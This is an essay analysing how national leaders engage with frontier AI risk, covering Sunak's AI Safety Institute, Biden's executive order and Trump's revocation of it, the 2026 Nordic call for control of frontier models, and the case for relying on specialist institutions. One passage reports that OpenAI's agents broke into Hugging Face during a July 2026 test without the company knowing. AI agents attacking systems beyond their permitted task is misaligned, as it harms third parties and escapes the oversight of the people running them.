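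The government published its analysis of the risks alongside the speech. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three parts: a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do, a report on security risks up to 2025 that drew on intelligence assessments, and a study of possible futures up to 2030. The Government Office for Science wrote the futures study after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September (GO-Science 2023). Sunak had met the company heads in May, and by October he also had an assessment from his own officials. Eight reviewers commented on the discussion paper, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting grand claims about AI.

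These papers did not commit the government to anything. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) says in an opening note that it is not a statement of government policy. The intelligence material was still useful, because company heads and academics could not have supplied it.

The government's main announcements from these months don't mention Sunak taking part in a rehearsal for an AI crisis. The scenarios to 2030 could have been the basis for one. Governments often keep such exercises private, so one may have taken place, but the public record gives no reason to credit him with it.

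On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff and Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The work on public services and national capability, which had dominated the April announcement, stayed in the department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information between companies, governments and the public. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and had no responsibility for release decisions. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell ministers and the developer but would have to leave any action to others.

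The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was a stronger commitment than the original £100 million grant, which came with no long-term promise. In his October speech, Sunak called that grant more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. This overstated the safety funding, because six months earlier the same money had also been meant for infrastructure and public service procurement. Britain may still have provided the most, since other governments were spending so little.

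### Biden and the White House in the same year

Biden did less in person and relied more on his staff. On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden "dropped by", according to the White House (2023), to tell them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reported that he also said "I hope you can educate us" and asked what they thought would best protect society. This was a poor briefing, because the people he asked for advice ran the companies he might have to restrain.

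The attendance list is more encouraging. It included the president's chief of staff, his national security adviser, the commerce secretary and the head of the White House science office, so most of the people who would have to turn a decision into orders heard the same conversation. A president who stays for a few minutes and leaves nine senior people to do the work may be using his time well, as long as they bring him a decision to make.

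On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The commitments included security testing before release and sharing information about risks, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September. This time the announcement led with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action.

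That action came on 30 October with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to submit the results of their safety tests to the government. Here Biden went further than Sunak, who relied on the companies' goodwill. The order also gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines. By July 2024 the agencies had reported completing every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Apple signed the voluntary commitments at the same time, bringing the number of companies to sixteen.

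### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and actions he cancelled together, many on unrelated subjects such as diversity programmes, according to Holland & Knight's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive reported that he regarded the duty to submit safety tests as burdensome and bad for innovation. Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The duty on companies had lasted less than fifteen months. Agencies' finished reports and guidance still existed, but nobody had to act on them.

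In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. It set up classified tests of their cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's. CIO Dive called the order an about-face and attributed the change to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model.

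Biden's order obliged companies to give the government their own test results. Trump's order lets officials test a model themselves, which provides better evidence, but only if the company agrees. It also rules out any licence or approval before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that a major developer could decline to take part.

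The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 kept his institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute. According to the institute, by June 2026 it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and was still testing models before their release. At that rate it would spend the Taskforce's original £100 million in about eighteen months. Hogarth was still chair. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute still had a link to Downing Street, though in a new form. That spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyber attacks from start to finish.

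The British institute began inside a department, without an act of Parliament, so a new government could have closed it almost as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order. By then it had some protection, because its staff would be hard to replace and companies were used to working with it. It also placed no legal duty on anyone, so no company had much reason to lobby for its closure. Biden's order, by contrast, had made demands on companies, and Trump had come to office wanting to undo his predecessor's work.

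The history of the American testing body supports this explanation. Biden's administration set up a US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it agreed to work with the British one. Trump's Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, in a statement that the online reference site Longterm Wiki lists among its sources. In both countries, a body for testing models continued after the leader who started it left office, but lost the word "safety" from its name. The arrangements that lasted were the ones that could not compel a company to do anything, which is a slightly awkward lesson for a leader.

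### Telling engagement from display

Asking what somebody must do differently the next day is enough for a single speech or meeting. Judging several months of engagement takes a few more questions:

1. **Could the leader check what the companies said?** Neither Sunak nor Biden showed much sign of this in May 2023. By October Sunak had intelligence assessments, a government study and a growing team of testers, although the team still needed the companies' permission to see unreleased models.
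2. **Did the leader obtain something that a minister could not?** Sunak's transfer of Ilott passes easily. His meeting with the company heads in May looks weaker, and so does his public conversation with Elon Musk after the summit.
3. **What did the leader give up?** Sunak accepted criticism for inviting China, and he spent time on a subject that few voters cared about. He gave up less money than it seemed. In the speech where he praised the £100 million for safety, he also mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.
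4. **Is anyone still doing the work after the leader has gone?** The British institute passes. The reporting duty in Biden's order fails, though it was the stronger measure while it lasted, so this question should not outweigh the others.

The questions leave out motive, which is hard to establish and matters less than people suppose. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. Gill also thought that Sunak sincerely believed the subject mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Both could be true, and the testers would have been equally useful whatever his motive.

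Matthew Gill also proposed judging the gamble after three years by whether Britain was at the forefront of an international scientific network, like the one for climate change, that set the global agenda on AI. By October 2026 it had partly succeeded. The government had given the institute the job of running the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI, and Bengio was in charge of the writing. But Norway's prime minister had gathered support for the September call on frontier models, and the meetings planned for November were in Paris, Dublin and Bridgetown.

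## The case for leaders taking personal charge

In September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, told the news agency NTB why he had been in touch with colleagues abroad about AI. He said "we" would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

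Støre's comparison is a good argument for government action, but it doesn't settle who in government should act. If a Norwegian arms company lost control of its products, a minister could probably deal with it under existing law. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Støre has no comparable hold over them, so he rang other leaders. People who want leaders to take charge in person rely on four claims:

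1. Frontier AI risk falls to several ministries at once, including defence, health, industry and foreign affairs, so only the head of government can settle the trade-offs.
2. The risk crosses borders, and only leaders can make and trade national commitments.
3. Events may move faster than ministries, so the person who must decide in an emergency should understand the subject beforehand.
4. Decisions that could harm everyone should rest with someone who answers to voters.

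Støre, other politicians, campaigners and some company heads have each supported parts of this argument. They seldom claim that only a leader will do, which is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

### Disputes between ministries

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Støre launched the September call for control of frontier models. Stubb said that AI would affect politics, the economy, security, science and humanity itself, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In a Politico interview summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, he named three dangers of poor oversight: biological weapons made with AI, cyber attacks by autonomous agents, and "killer robots".

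In most governments, a health ministry would handle an engineered epidemic, a cyber agency the agents, and the defence and foreign ministries the weapons. Their aims can conflict. Limiting the information models provide about pathogens might slow vaccine research, and a defence ministry that wants autonomous weapons will resist a foreign ministry that wants to ban them.

A minister with a strong mandate might still manage without the leader taking charge. On 12 November 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, agreed a wide-ranging joint statement without their prime ministers, covering computing infrastructure, defence, AI security and international governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes plans for the two countries' AI institutes to share testing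 methods and for their defence bodies to look for joint projects.

However, the ministers committed only to "explore" working together in these areas, which required no department to give anything up. They also built on a partnership that Støre and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had agreed in December 2024. The American voluntary commitments of 2023 likewise began with a leader, and a minister then extended them.

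A minister can settle a dispute as long as colleagues believe the leader would back the minister. The leader has to create that belief and sometimes confirm it by stepping in when a powerful colleague refuses to give way. The leader is needed for this, but it might require only a handful of decisions a year, which is much less than taking charge.

Finland fits the claim poorly. As president, Stubb has little say in domestic matters, so he cannot settle disputes between Finnish ministries over data centres. That is the job of the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, who also signed the call. Stubb's leading role in the call makes more sense as diplomacy.

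### Commitments between states

Opening the General Debate on 22 September, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said of AI, "Because this affects us all, global coordination is indispensable," according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. He compared AI with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rival governments set up ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation. Six days earlier he had warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

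Such a race could start innocently. A country that requires strict tests may lose investment to one that doesn't, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. To break the deadlock, someone has to be able to promise that their country will act if the others do, and that promise has to bind the country's industry and defence ministries as well as its diplomats. A leader can usually make that promise more credibly than a minister.

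Stubb described the options as competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and chose cooperation. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, quote a Norwegian version in which the last option is slowing development down. In that version, Stubb chose cooperation over the slowdown that several company heads were then requesting. Støre came closer to the company heads' position, saying that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control, although the call itself did not ask for a slowdown.

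Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. The IAEA's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state has to agree to let inspectors in, and few ministers could concede that without the leader's approval. Specialists then do most of the work. The comparison therefore supports a limited period of intensive bargaining by leaders, followed by years of little involvement.

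Leaders also have to judge which forum has a chance of succeeding. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to leave the choice open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the work because they are more focused than the UN.

In his General Assembly speech, Stubb listed AI among the problems that need multilateral cooperation, according to Anews' *Finland warns of spreading conflicts, calls for more cooperation* (2026). Where broad cooperation fails, he favours "plurilateralism", alliances of willing states that support the UN system without replacing it. He also wanted world leaders to gather for a new "San Francisco moment", after the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. He was speaking about the world order in general, as Calea Europeană's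 *Stubb pledează la ONU pentru "plurilateralism" și un "nou moment San Francisco"* shows, so his proposal only indirectly supports a leaders' meeting on AI.

One objection is that ministers can commit a country too. Foreign ministers signed the call for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries attended a later online meeting about it, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, but these included Romania's foreign minister. Experts were then to look at how to make AI safer and at possible international mechanisms. None of this proves that ministers could agree to something that required sacrifices from their countries, since a foreign minister can easily endorse a text that binds nobody.

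For the same reason, the call is weak evidence of what leaders can achieve. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reported Professor Morten Goodwin's criticism that it had no real power. When an interviewer asked Micaelsen what a call like this changes, he more or less granted the point, saying that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had because a few companies in a few countries lead the research. That is a fair answer, but it exposes a difficulty for small countries. A government with no frontier company in its territory cannot offer to restrain one in exchange for commitments from others.

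Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump used his speech there to reject any global plan to control AI and to promise that his country would encourage the technology. He engaged with the subject personally, and he refused. This fits the claim that leaders make national commitments, since no American diplomat can now agree to such a plan unless Trump changes his mind. Stubb argued that some kind of guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. He may be right, but he still has to persuade the two presidents, and more personal engagement from them could as easily make a refusal firmer as lead to an agreement.

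### Speed in an emergency

The signatories of the September call cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Guterres said much the same. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues gave a similar warning in *Science* in 2024, though they mainly asked for stronger institutions and more research funding. Fast progress alone is a reason to hire more experts, but it doesn't show that a president should study the subject.

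The argument also depends on the claim that some emergency decisions will reach leaders whether or not they are ready. Emergency powers often belong to the leader's office, and foreign leaders may call and expect an answer. The signatories propose an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which would create another occasion for such decisions. Whoever attended would have to weigh unfamiliar evidence at short notice, some of it from companies with a stake in the result.

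AI incidents can unfold faster than leaders can respond. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even a fully briefed president could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that they were involved.

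Speed is also an argument against relying on leaders. In a fast attack on a power grid, engineers and network operators would have to act first, and requiring them to wait for the prime minister could make things worse. A leader can do more good beforehand by settling who may disconnect a system without asking, what they must report, and which decisions the leader must make. Officials can draft that plan, but they cannot give themselves the leader's powers.

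The most worrying objection to personal preparation is that a few hours of briefing may give a leader false confidence. After meeting several company heads and watching a demonstration, a leader may feel qualified to overrule specialists. Short lists of dangers can mislead too. Stubb's list combined killer robots, which a state builds on purpose, with agents that might carry out attacks nobody ordered. Stubb may understand the difference, but a leader who knew only the list could respond to an accident as if it were an attack by a foreign state, which might be disastrous.

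Supporters of preparation can reply that ignorance does not make a leader cautious. An unprepared leader still has to decide, and may depend on whichever adviser speaks most confidently. Good briefings cover what the specialists don't know and why they disagree. Rehearsals help more, because leaders can make mistakes in front of people who can correct them. In an exercise, a prime minister might order a model shut down and then learn that copies are running in another country.

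This reply holds when the preparation is good. Two hours with a persuasive chief executive could be worse than no briefing if it leads a prime minister to overrule a capable deputy. Leaders who take this argument seriously should therefore care more about who briefs them and about practising with the people they would rely on than about how many AI events they attend.

### Answering to voters

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, objected then to unelected technology executives making decisions about advanced AI. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, went further in September 2026. Companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, he argued, and governments should do the job they do with every other industry. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wanted every country to do four things:

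- require licences both before companies develop systems and before they release them;
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant;
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build more capable successors;
- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

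Some politicians have similar worries about who is in control. Guterres said the danger was "technology without accountability". Emmanuel Macron wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of promoting a race without ethical limits.

AI companies have also asked governments to act. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Aguirre reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Their view that their own industry needs outside control deserves attention, even though companies can have commercial reasons for wanting rules. However, presidents and prime ministers can often respond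 to such requests through ministers rather than personally.

Aguirre's proposals have the same gap. Licences, liability and criminal penalties normally require legislation, so parliaments would have to pass most of his list. Members of parliament answer to voters, and in many countries ministers answer to parliament. Accountability to voters is therefore a good reason to take these decisions away from company boards and to give regulators political direction, but a weaker reason to prefer a prime minister to an elected minister. The prime minister's main advantage is that voters know whom to blame.

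National elections also exclude many of the people at risk. An American president answers to American voters, but a model released in California could harm people in Kenya or Barbados who have no vote in the United States. Some governments don't face competitive elections. The foreign ministers who signed for Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates serve hereditary rulers. Negotiation between countries can give outsiders some influence, but it depends on commitments between states, which have all the problems already discussed.

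Voters may also want something different from what Guterres or Aguirre wants. Americans elected Trump, who promises to encourage AI, though his enthusiasm may not be widely shared. According to Digital Watch's *UN climate chief calls for action on AI, energy and finance*, 57% of more than 5,000 American adults surveyed considered AI's risks to society high, while only a quarter rated its benefits as significant. The survey predates the COP30 climate conference of November 2025, so it does not reflect the incidents of 2026.

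The survey is a poor guide to what people want from a president. People can think a risk is high without wanting the government to act on it, let alone the president in person. Many of the answers also concerned everyday uses of AI. Most respondents doubted that they could recognise AI-generated content, and they disliked AI in religion and matchmaking but were happier with it in weather forecasting and medical research. A person worried about fake videos and a person worried about engineered pathogens both count equally towards the 57%.

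A better question would name an action and its trade-off. For example, it could ask whether the government should require independent testing of advanced models even if that delays useful products, or whether the head of government should spend time on AI that would otherwise go to health or housing. Election results are an even rougher measure, because people vote on many issues at once. Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, responded to the November 2026 Senate elections with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning", but he is an advocate for one of those issues.

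Leaders can be accountable without following the polls. In the usual view of representative government, they use their judgement and voters decide later whether to keep them. That works tolerably well for taxes or roads, which the next government can change, but less well for a catastrophe, which voting somebody out can't repair. If a decision about frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, people need some control before the leader makes it, such as published test results and questions in parliament. Giving one elected person more decisions could reduce that control.

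### If only some of the claims hold

If no useful international agreement is possible for several years because the United States or China will not join, leaders have little to gain from spending months on negotiations. They still need to settle disputes between ministries, take regular briefings from people who can check the companies' claims, rehearse a crisis, and decide who may act without permission in an emergency. This might take a few days a year.

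A strong minister could reduce the leader's load further by handling most domestic disputes. The leader would still have to prepare, because they would keep the emergency powers and still take calls from other leaders. The case for preparation is therefore the hardest part of the argument to dismiss. Preparation requires little of the leader, and the case for it doesn't depend on agreement from other countries or a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The case would lose much of its force only if emergencies developed slowly enough for officials to brief the leader as they unfolded.

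Weak public support would matter more for negotiations than for preparation. Few people would object to a prime minister rehearsing the response to a cyber attack. But a leader who accepts costly limits on AI that voters do not want may be making a promise the next government will break. Other countries know this, particularly since Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and will offer less in return.

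A leader therefore has a duty to lead negotiations only if, in addition to the four claims, other governments are willing to bargain and the leader has something to offer them. Trump governs the country where most of the leading companies are based, so he has a great deal to offer, but he has rejected the idea. Støre is willing but has no frontier company to restrain, so he can mainly help by bringing other governments together.

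## The case for leaving the work to specialists and institutions

Leaders with little to bargain with may make the best use of their office by setting up a competent body, funding it and staying out of the detail. Diplomats have held a similar view since at least the fifteenth century, complaining about rulers who negotiate in person.

### Why diplomats wanted to keep rulers apart

Philippe de Commynes concluded that great princes who want to stay friends should never meet, a remark that Young (2009) uses as an epigraph in *Bilateral summits*. Commynes was serving the Duke of Burgundy in 1468 when Louis XI of France visited the duke at Péronne. The duke came to believe that Louis had stirred up Liège against its bishop, the duke's kinsman, and shut the castle gates with the king inside. To get out, Louis had to swear to a peace and agree to march on Liège, his own ally.

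Commynes' reasons mostly concerned wounded pride. Courtiers revive old quarrels, one ruler's retinue looks shabbier than the other's, and the jokes eventually reach the person they are about. When a German prince stayed in Brussels, the duke's servants complained that the prince's men had put dirty boots on fine beds, and the Germans complained about Burgundian extravagance.

In later centuries resident ambassadors did most of the negotiating. Reynolds writes in *The prime minister as world statesman* that the idea of a country's political leader also being its chief negotiator is essentially a twentieth-century one. He credits Neville Chamberlain with pioneering modern summits in 1938, when Chamberlain flew to Germany three times to see Hitler.

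In *Diplomacy* (1939), the former British diplomat Harold Nicolson called it dangerous for democracies to let politicians negotiate in person. He argued that a visiting minister has too little time for patient work, while the public expects a result. Honours may tire the minister or go to his head. He may avoid an awkward question so as not to offend his host, and his cabinet may disown what he agreed. An ambassador can call on the foreign ministry regularly without raising anyone's hopes, and writes down what happened. Nicolson defined diplomacy as "the art of negotiating agreements in precise and ratifiable form", and he thought conversation a poor substitute for that.

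Nicolson was mainly criticising the travelling foreign secretary, so his argument counts against sending ministers almost as much as sending prime ministers. He allowed that some conferences needed the prime minister, and in *Marginal Comment* (Nicolson, 1945) he accepted that the Soviet, American and British leaders would have to keep meeting after the war because power was so concentrated. Power over frontier AI is also concentrated, so his exception might cover a meeting between the presidents of the United States and China, but it would hardly cover a video call among 31 countries.

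Tony Blair's talks with George W. Bush before the Iraq war show how misunderstandings arise. Blair wanted Washington to back an Israeli–Palestinian peace process in return for British support. According to Reynolds (2013), in *Summit Diplomacy*, Bush seems to have sounded encouraging, but he put nothing on paper and never delivered. A professional negotiator would probably have asked for a written commitment.

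George Ball, a senior State Department official in the 1960s, was a prominent American critic of summits. Critics worry about what happens when leaders' talks fail. Ambassadors who reach deadlock can ask their government for new instructions, and it can send somebody more senior. If two presidents fall out, there is nobody more senior to send, and their officials have to work around a public refusal.

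Giauque (2001) points out in *Bilateral Summit Diplomacy in Western European and Transatlantic Relations, 1956–63* that many critics of summits were diplomats who resented politicians taking over their work. Nicolson himself thought vanity was the most common fault among diplomats, so handing the talks to them would not remove that vanity. But Giauque, a historian who did not share the diplomats' professional stake, also reached a mostly negative verdict on the leaders' meetings he studied.

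AI makes some of the objections stronger. At Évian, the G7 leaders had one working lunch with AI executives on a subject that divides scientists. Nicolson's complaint that democracies prefer "a vague and comforting formula" to a binding definition fits most AI declarations fairly well. *Hollow at the Top*, a critique of summits in general, warns that people who hoped for action and saw only a show may lose confidence in politics. *Summit Diplomacy Coming of Age* (2006), published by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that the quality of summits has not kept pace with their number. Four high-level gatherings on AI took place between 9 November and 4 December 2026 alone.

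The old objections concern negotiation, and they are a good argument against sending leaders abroad too often. But none of this gives a prime minister a reason to skip briefings or crisis rehearsals at home.

### What the specialists have produced

Leaders and ministers agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their countries' AI safety institutes, and the network began work that November. The AI Security Institute lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 they held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information and cyber security. A year later they published guidance on automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which starts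 with how to define a test's purpose and choose a suitable test. This guidance is useful because two institutes that test the same model in different ways may get different results, and the developer can then cite the more favourable one.

The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it adopted its current name after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" and names Britain as coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives trust and "confident adoption" as reasons for the work, a milder purpose than preventing catastrophe.

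The American institute hosted the San Diego talks ten months after the Trump administration scrapped plans for institute staff to attend the Paris summit. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the institute, the talks produced a "preliminary consensus" reflecting many of the institute's efforts. The talks are probably the best evidence for leaving the work to specialists, because a government that rejects any global plan for AI still let its engineers compare test methods with foreign colleagues. NIST also promised that the institute would continue to advocate for American interests, so the network's scientists are not all neutral.

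The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared as an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025 and February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute to it. It summarizes for governments what AI models can do, what might go wrong and how strong the evidence is, and by design it recommends no policies.

Standards bodies have moved more slowly. Writing a standard usually takes years, while frontier models can change within months. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for detailed standards to support the EU's AI Act. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, but it covers the company's processes, so a certificate is little evidence of whether a particular model could help somebody make a weapon.

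The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission and applies the AI Act to general-purpose models, with help from a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and ask a company to deal with a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. Companies have to take fines of that size seriously even when national leaders are paying little attention to AI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has also called on governments to enforce existing law. The Office's main limit is that a developer can avoid many of its demands by keeping a model out of Europe.

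### Causes that fall with their leaders

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, and Charles de Gaulle met fifteen times between 1958 and 1963, then signed a sweeping treaty of cooperation. By then most of Adenauer's cabinet feared he was following de Gaulle too closely. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that weakened it, and Adenauer's coalition forced him to retire within the year. Giauque judges that the relationship between the two countries stalled until de Gaulle left office in 1969. The European Common Market, which had its own rules and staff, kept operating.

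Biden's executive order on AI had a similar fate, which points to another danger of leaders' attention. A president who puts his name to a technical programme gives his opponents a reason to dislike it. When Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American testing institute in 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned to move three of its officials to the White House. Foreign governments may find it harder to trust test results from a body that is renamed to suit the president.

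A leader's involvement doesn't have to make the subject partisan. In Britain, a Labour government kept Sunak's institute. Even if Biden had left all the work on his order to his commerce secretary, it would still have been a Biden policy, and Trump might still have cancelled it.

### What the specialists cannot decide

National leaders did much to create the institutions whose supporters would like to keep leaders at a distance. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credits the Bletchley summit with the first two AI safety institutes and the start of the scientific report. At the time, Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank whose staff had argued for an expert panel and helped sketch out an institute before the summit. The ideas came at least partly from specialists, and a prime minister adopted them.

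Not every institute needed a summit. Singapore's began as a Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and took its present role two years later. Once a few countries have such a body, a minister elsewhere can copy it, but the copies tend to be small. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, Australia A$29.9 million over four, and Singapore about S$10 million a year. Each gets very roughly £4 million to £6 million a year, compared with £66 million for the British institute in 2026. Sunak's backing is a likely reason for the gap, although Britain also has Google DeepMind and plenty of researchers to hire. Biden's support achieved less because Congress controls the money. His institute received $10 million in March 2024, and Congress responded to a request for more by making cuts.

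Getting access to models required both political leaders, who could obtain promises from companies, and specialists, who could write the test protocols. The leading companies promised Sunak's government early access in 2023, but the press reported the next spring that many were still not letting outsiders test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

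The specialists' most serious limit is that test results cannot settle what a government should do. Suppose an institute finds that a new model can attack a power company's network without human help. The government could press the developer to delay the release, restrict the model to vetted users, warn allies, or do nothing because a foreign company is about to release something similar. Each option affects security, trade and relations with other countries. Testers can estimate the danger, but they have no mandate to decide how much money or goodwill the country should give up to reduce it.

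Leaders have not done much better. According to Cuéllar, participants in the closed final session at Bletchley Park discussed how to define the thresholds at which AI systems become dangerous, but did not settle the question. It remained unsettled after the September 2026 call.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Because European lawmakers agreed these rules in advance, the AI Office doesn't need a leader's permission each time a model exceeds the threshold. The threshold is crude, because a model trained with less computing power can also be dangerous, and exceeding it does not stop a release. Leaders could also still intervene when the Office uses its powers. If it proposed a huge fine on an American company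 during a trade dispute, several of them would probably call the president of the Commission.

### Founding institutions and defending them

The origins of the Common Market suggest a sensible division of labour between leaders and officials. French and German officials had negotiated for more than a year before reaching deadlock in October 1956. On 6 November, during the Suez crisis and against his foreign minister's advice, Adenauer spent a day in Paris with the French premier, Guy Mollet, and they reached an outline agreement on most of the open problems. According to Giauque, the two men mainly discussed the world situation and European cooperation, left the technical agreements to their subordinates and bluntly ordered them to settle. The Treaty of Rome followed in March 1957.

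In the strongest version of the case for specialists, leaders set up institutions and defend them, and the institutions do the continuing work. Setting up a testing body for frontier AI properly would include deciding what its findings trigger, preferably in law, and funding it for several years. Defending the body takes less time, but leaders cannot put it off. A company may withdraw the testers' access just before an important release, or the testers may report something that a large investor does not want published. The body's director is unlikely to win such a dispute without the leader's support.

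A leader can't defend an institute after leaving office, which is a good reason to write its powers into law. Britain's institute outlasted Sunak without powers in law. An institute that could hold back the release of an AI model would have faced more opposition, and his successors would have had to defend it much more often.

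## The case for putting growth, access and national advantage first

The arguments for personal leadership and for strong institutions both assume that frontier AI risk deserves much of a government's attention. Many politicians would rather focus on something else. Donald Trump and his vice-president, J. D. Vance, want the American economy to grow faster and the country to keep its lead in AI. Mia Mottley of Barbados and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, are more concerned about the billions of people whom AI might leave behind. European leaders want to depend less on American models. Each of these aims conflicts with safety in a different way, and they also conflict with each other, although people sometimes group them together as "innovation" and set them against safety.

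### Growth and the American lead

On 11 February 2025, Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not "AI safety". He compared AI with the steam engine and argued that too much regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). As an example, he said the European Union's data protection law forced small firms to keep paying for legal advice or risk huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that his government would keep dangerous capabilities from its adversaries. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

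*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute in Washington, praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people build and sell new things without first proving to an official that they are safe.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody sees the harm done by delay. If tests hold back a useful medical model for a year, the patients it would have helped never find out. A released model that hurts somebody makes the news, so nervous officials will tend to refuse permission too often. Caution in one country also doesn't slow down the others. If a less careful government builds the strongest models first, the careful country gives up its lead and the world is no safer.

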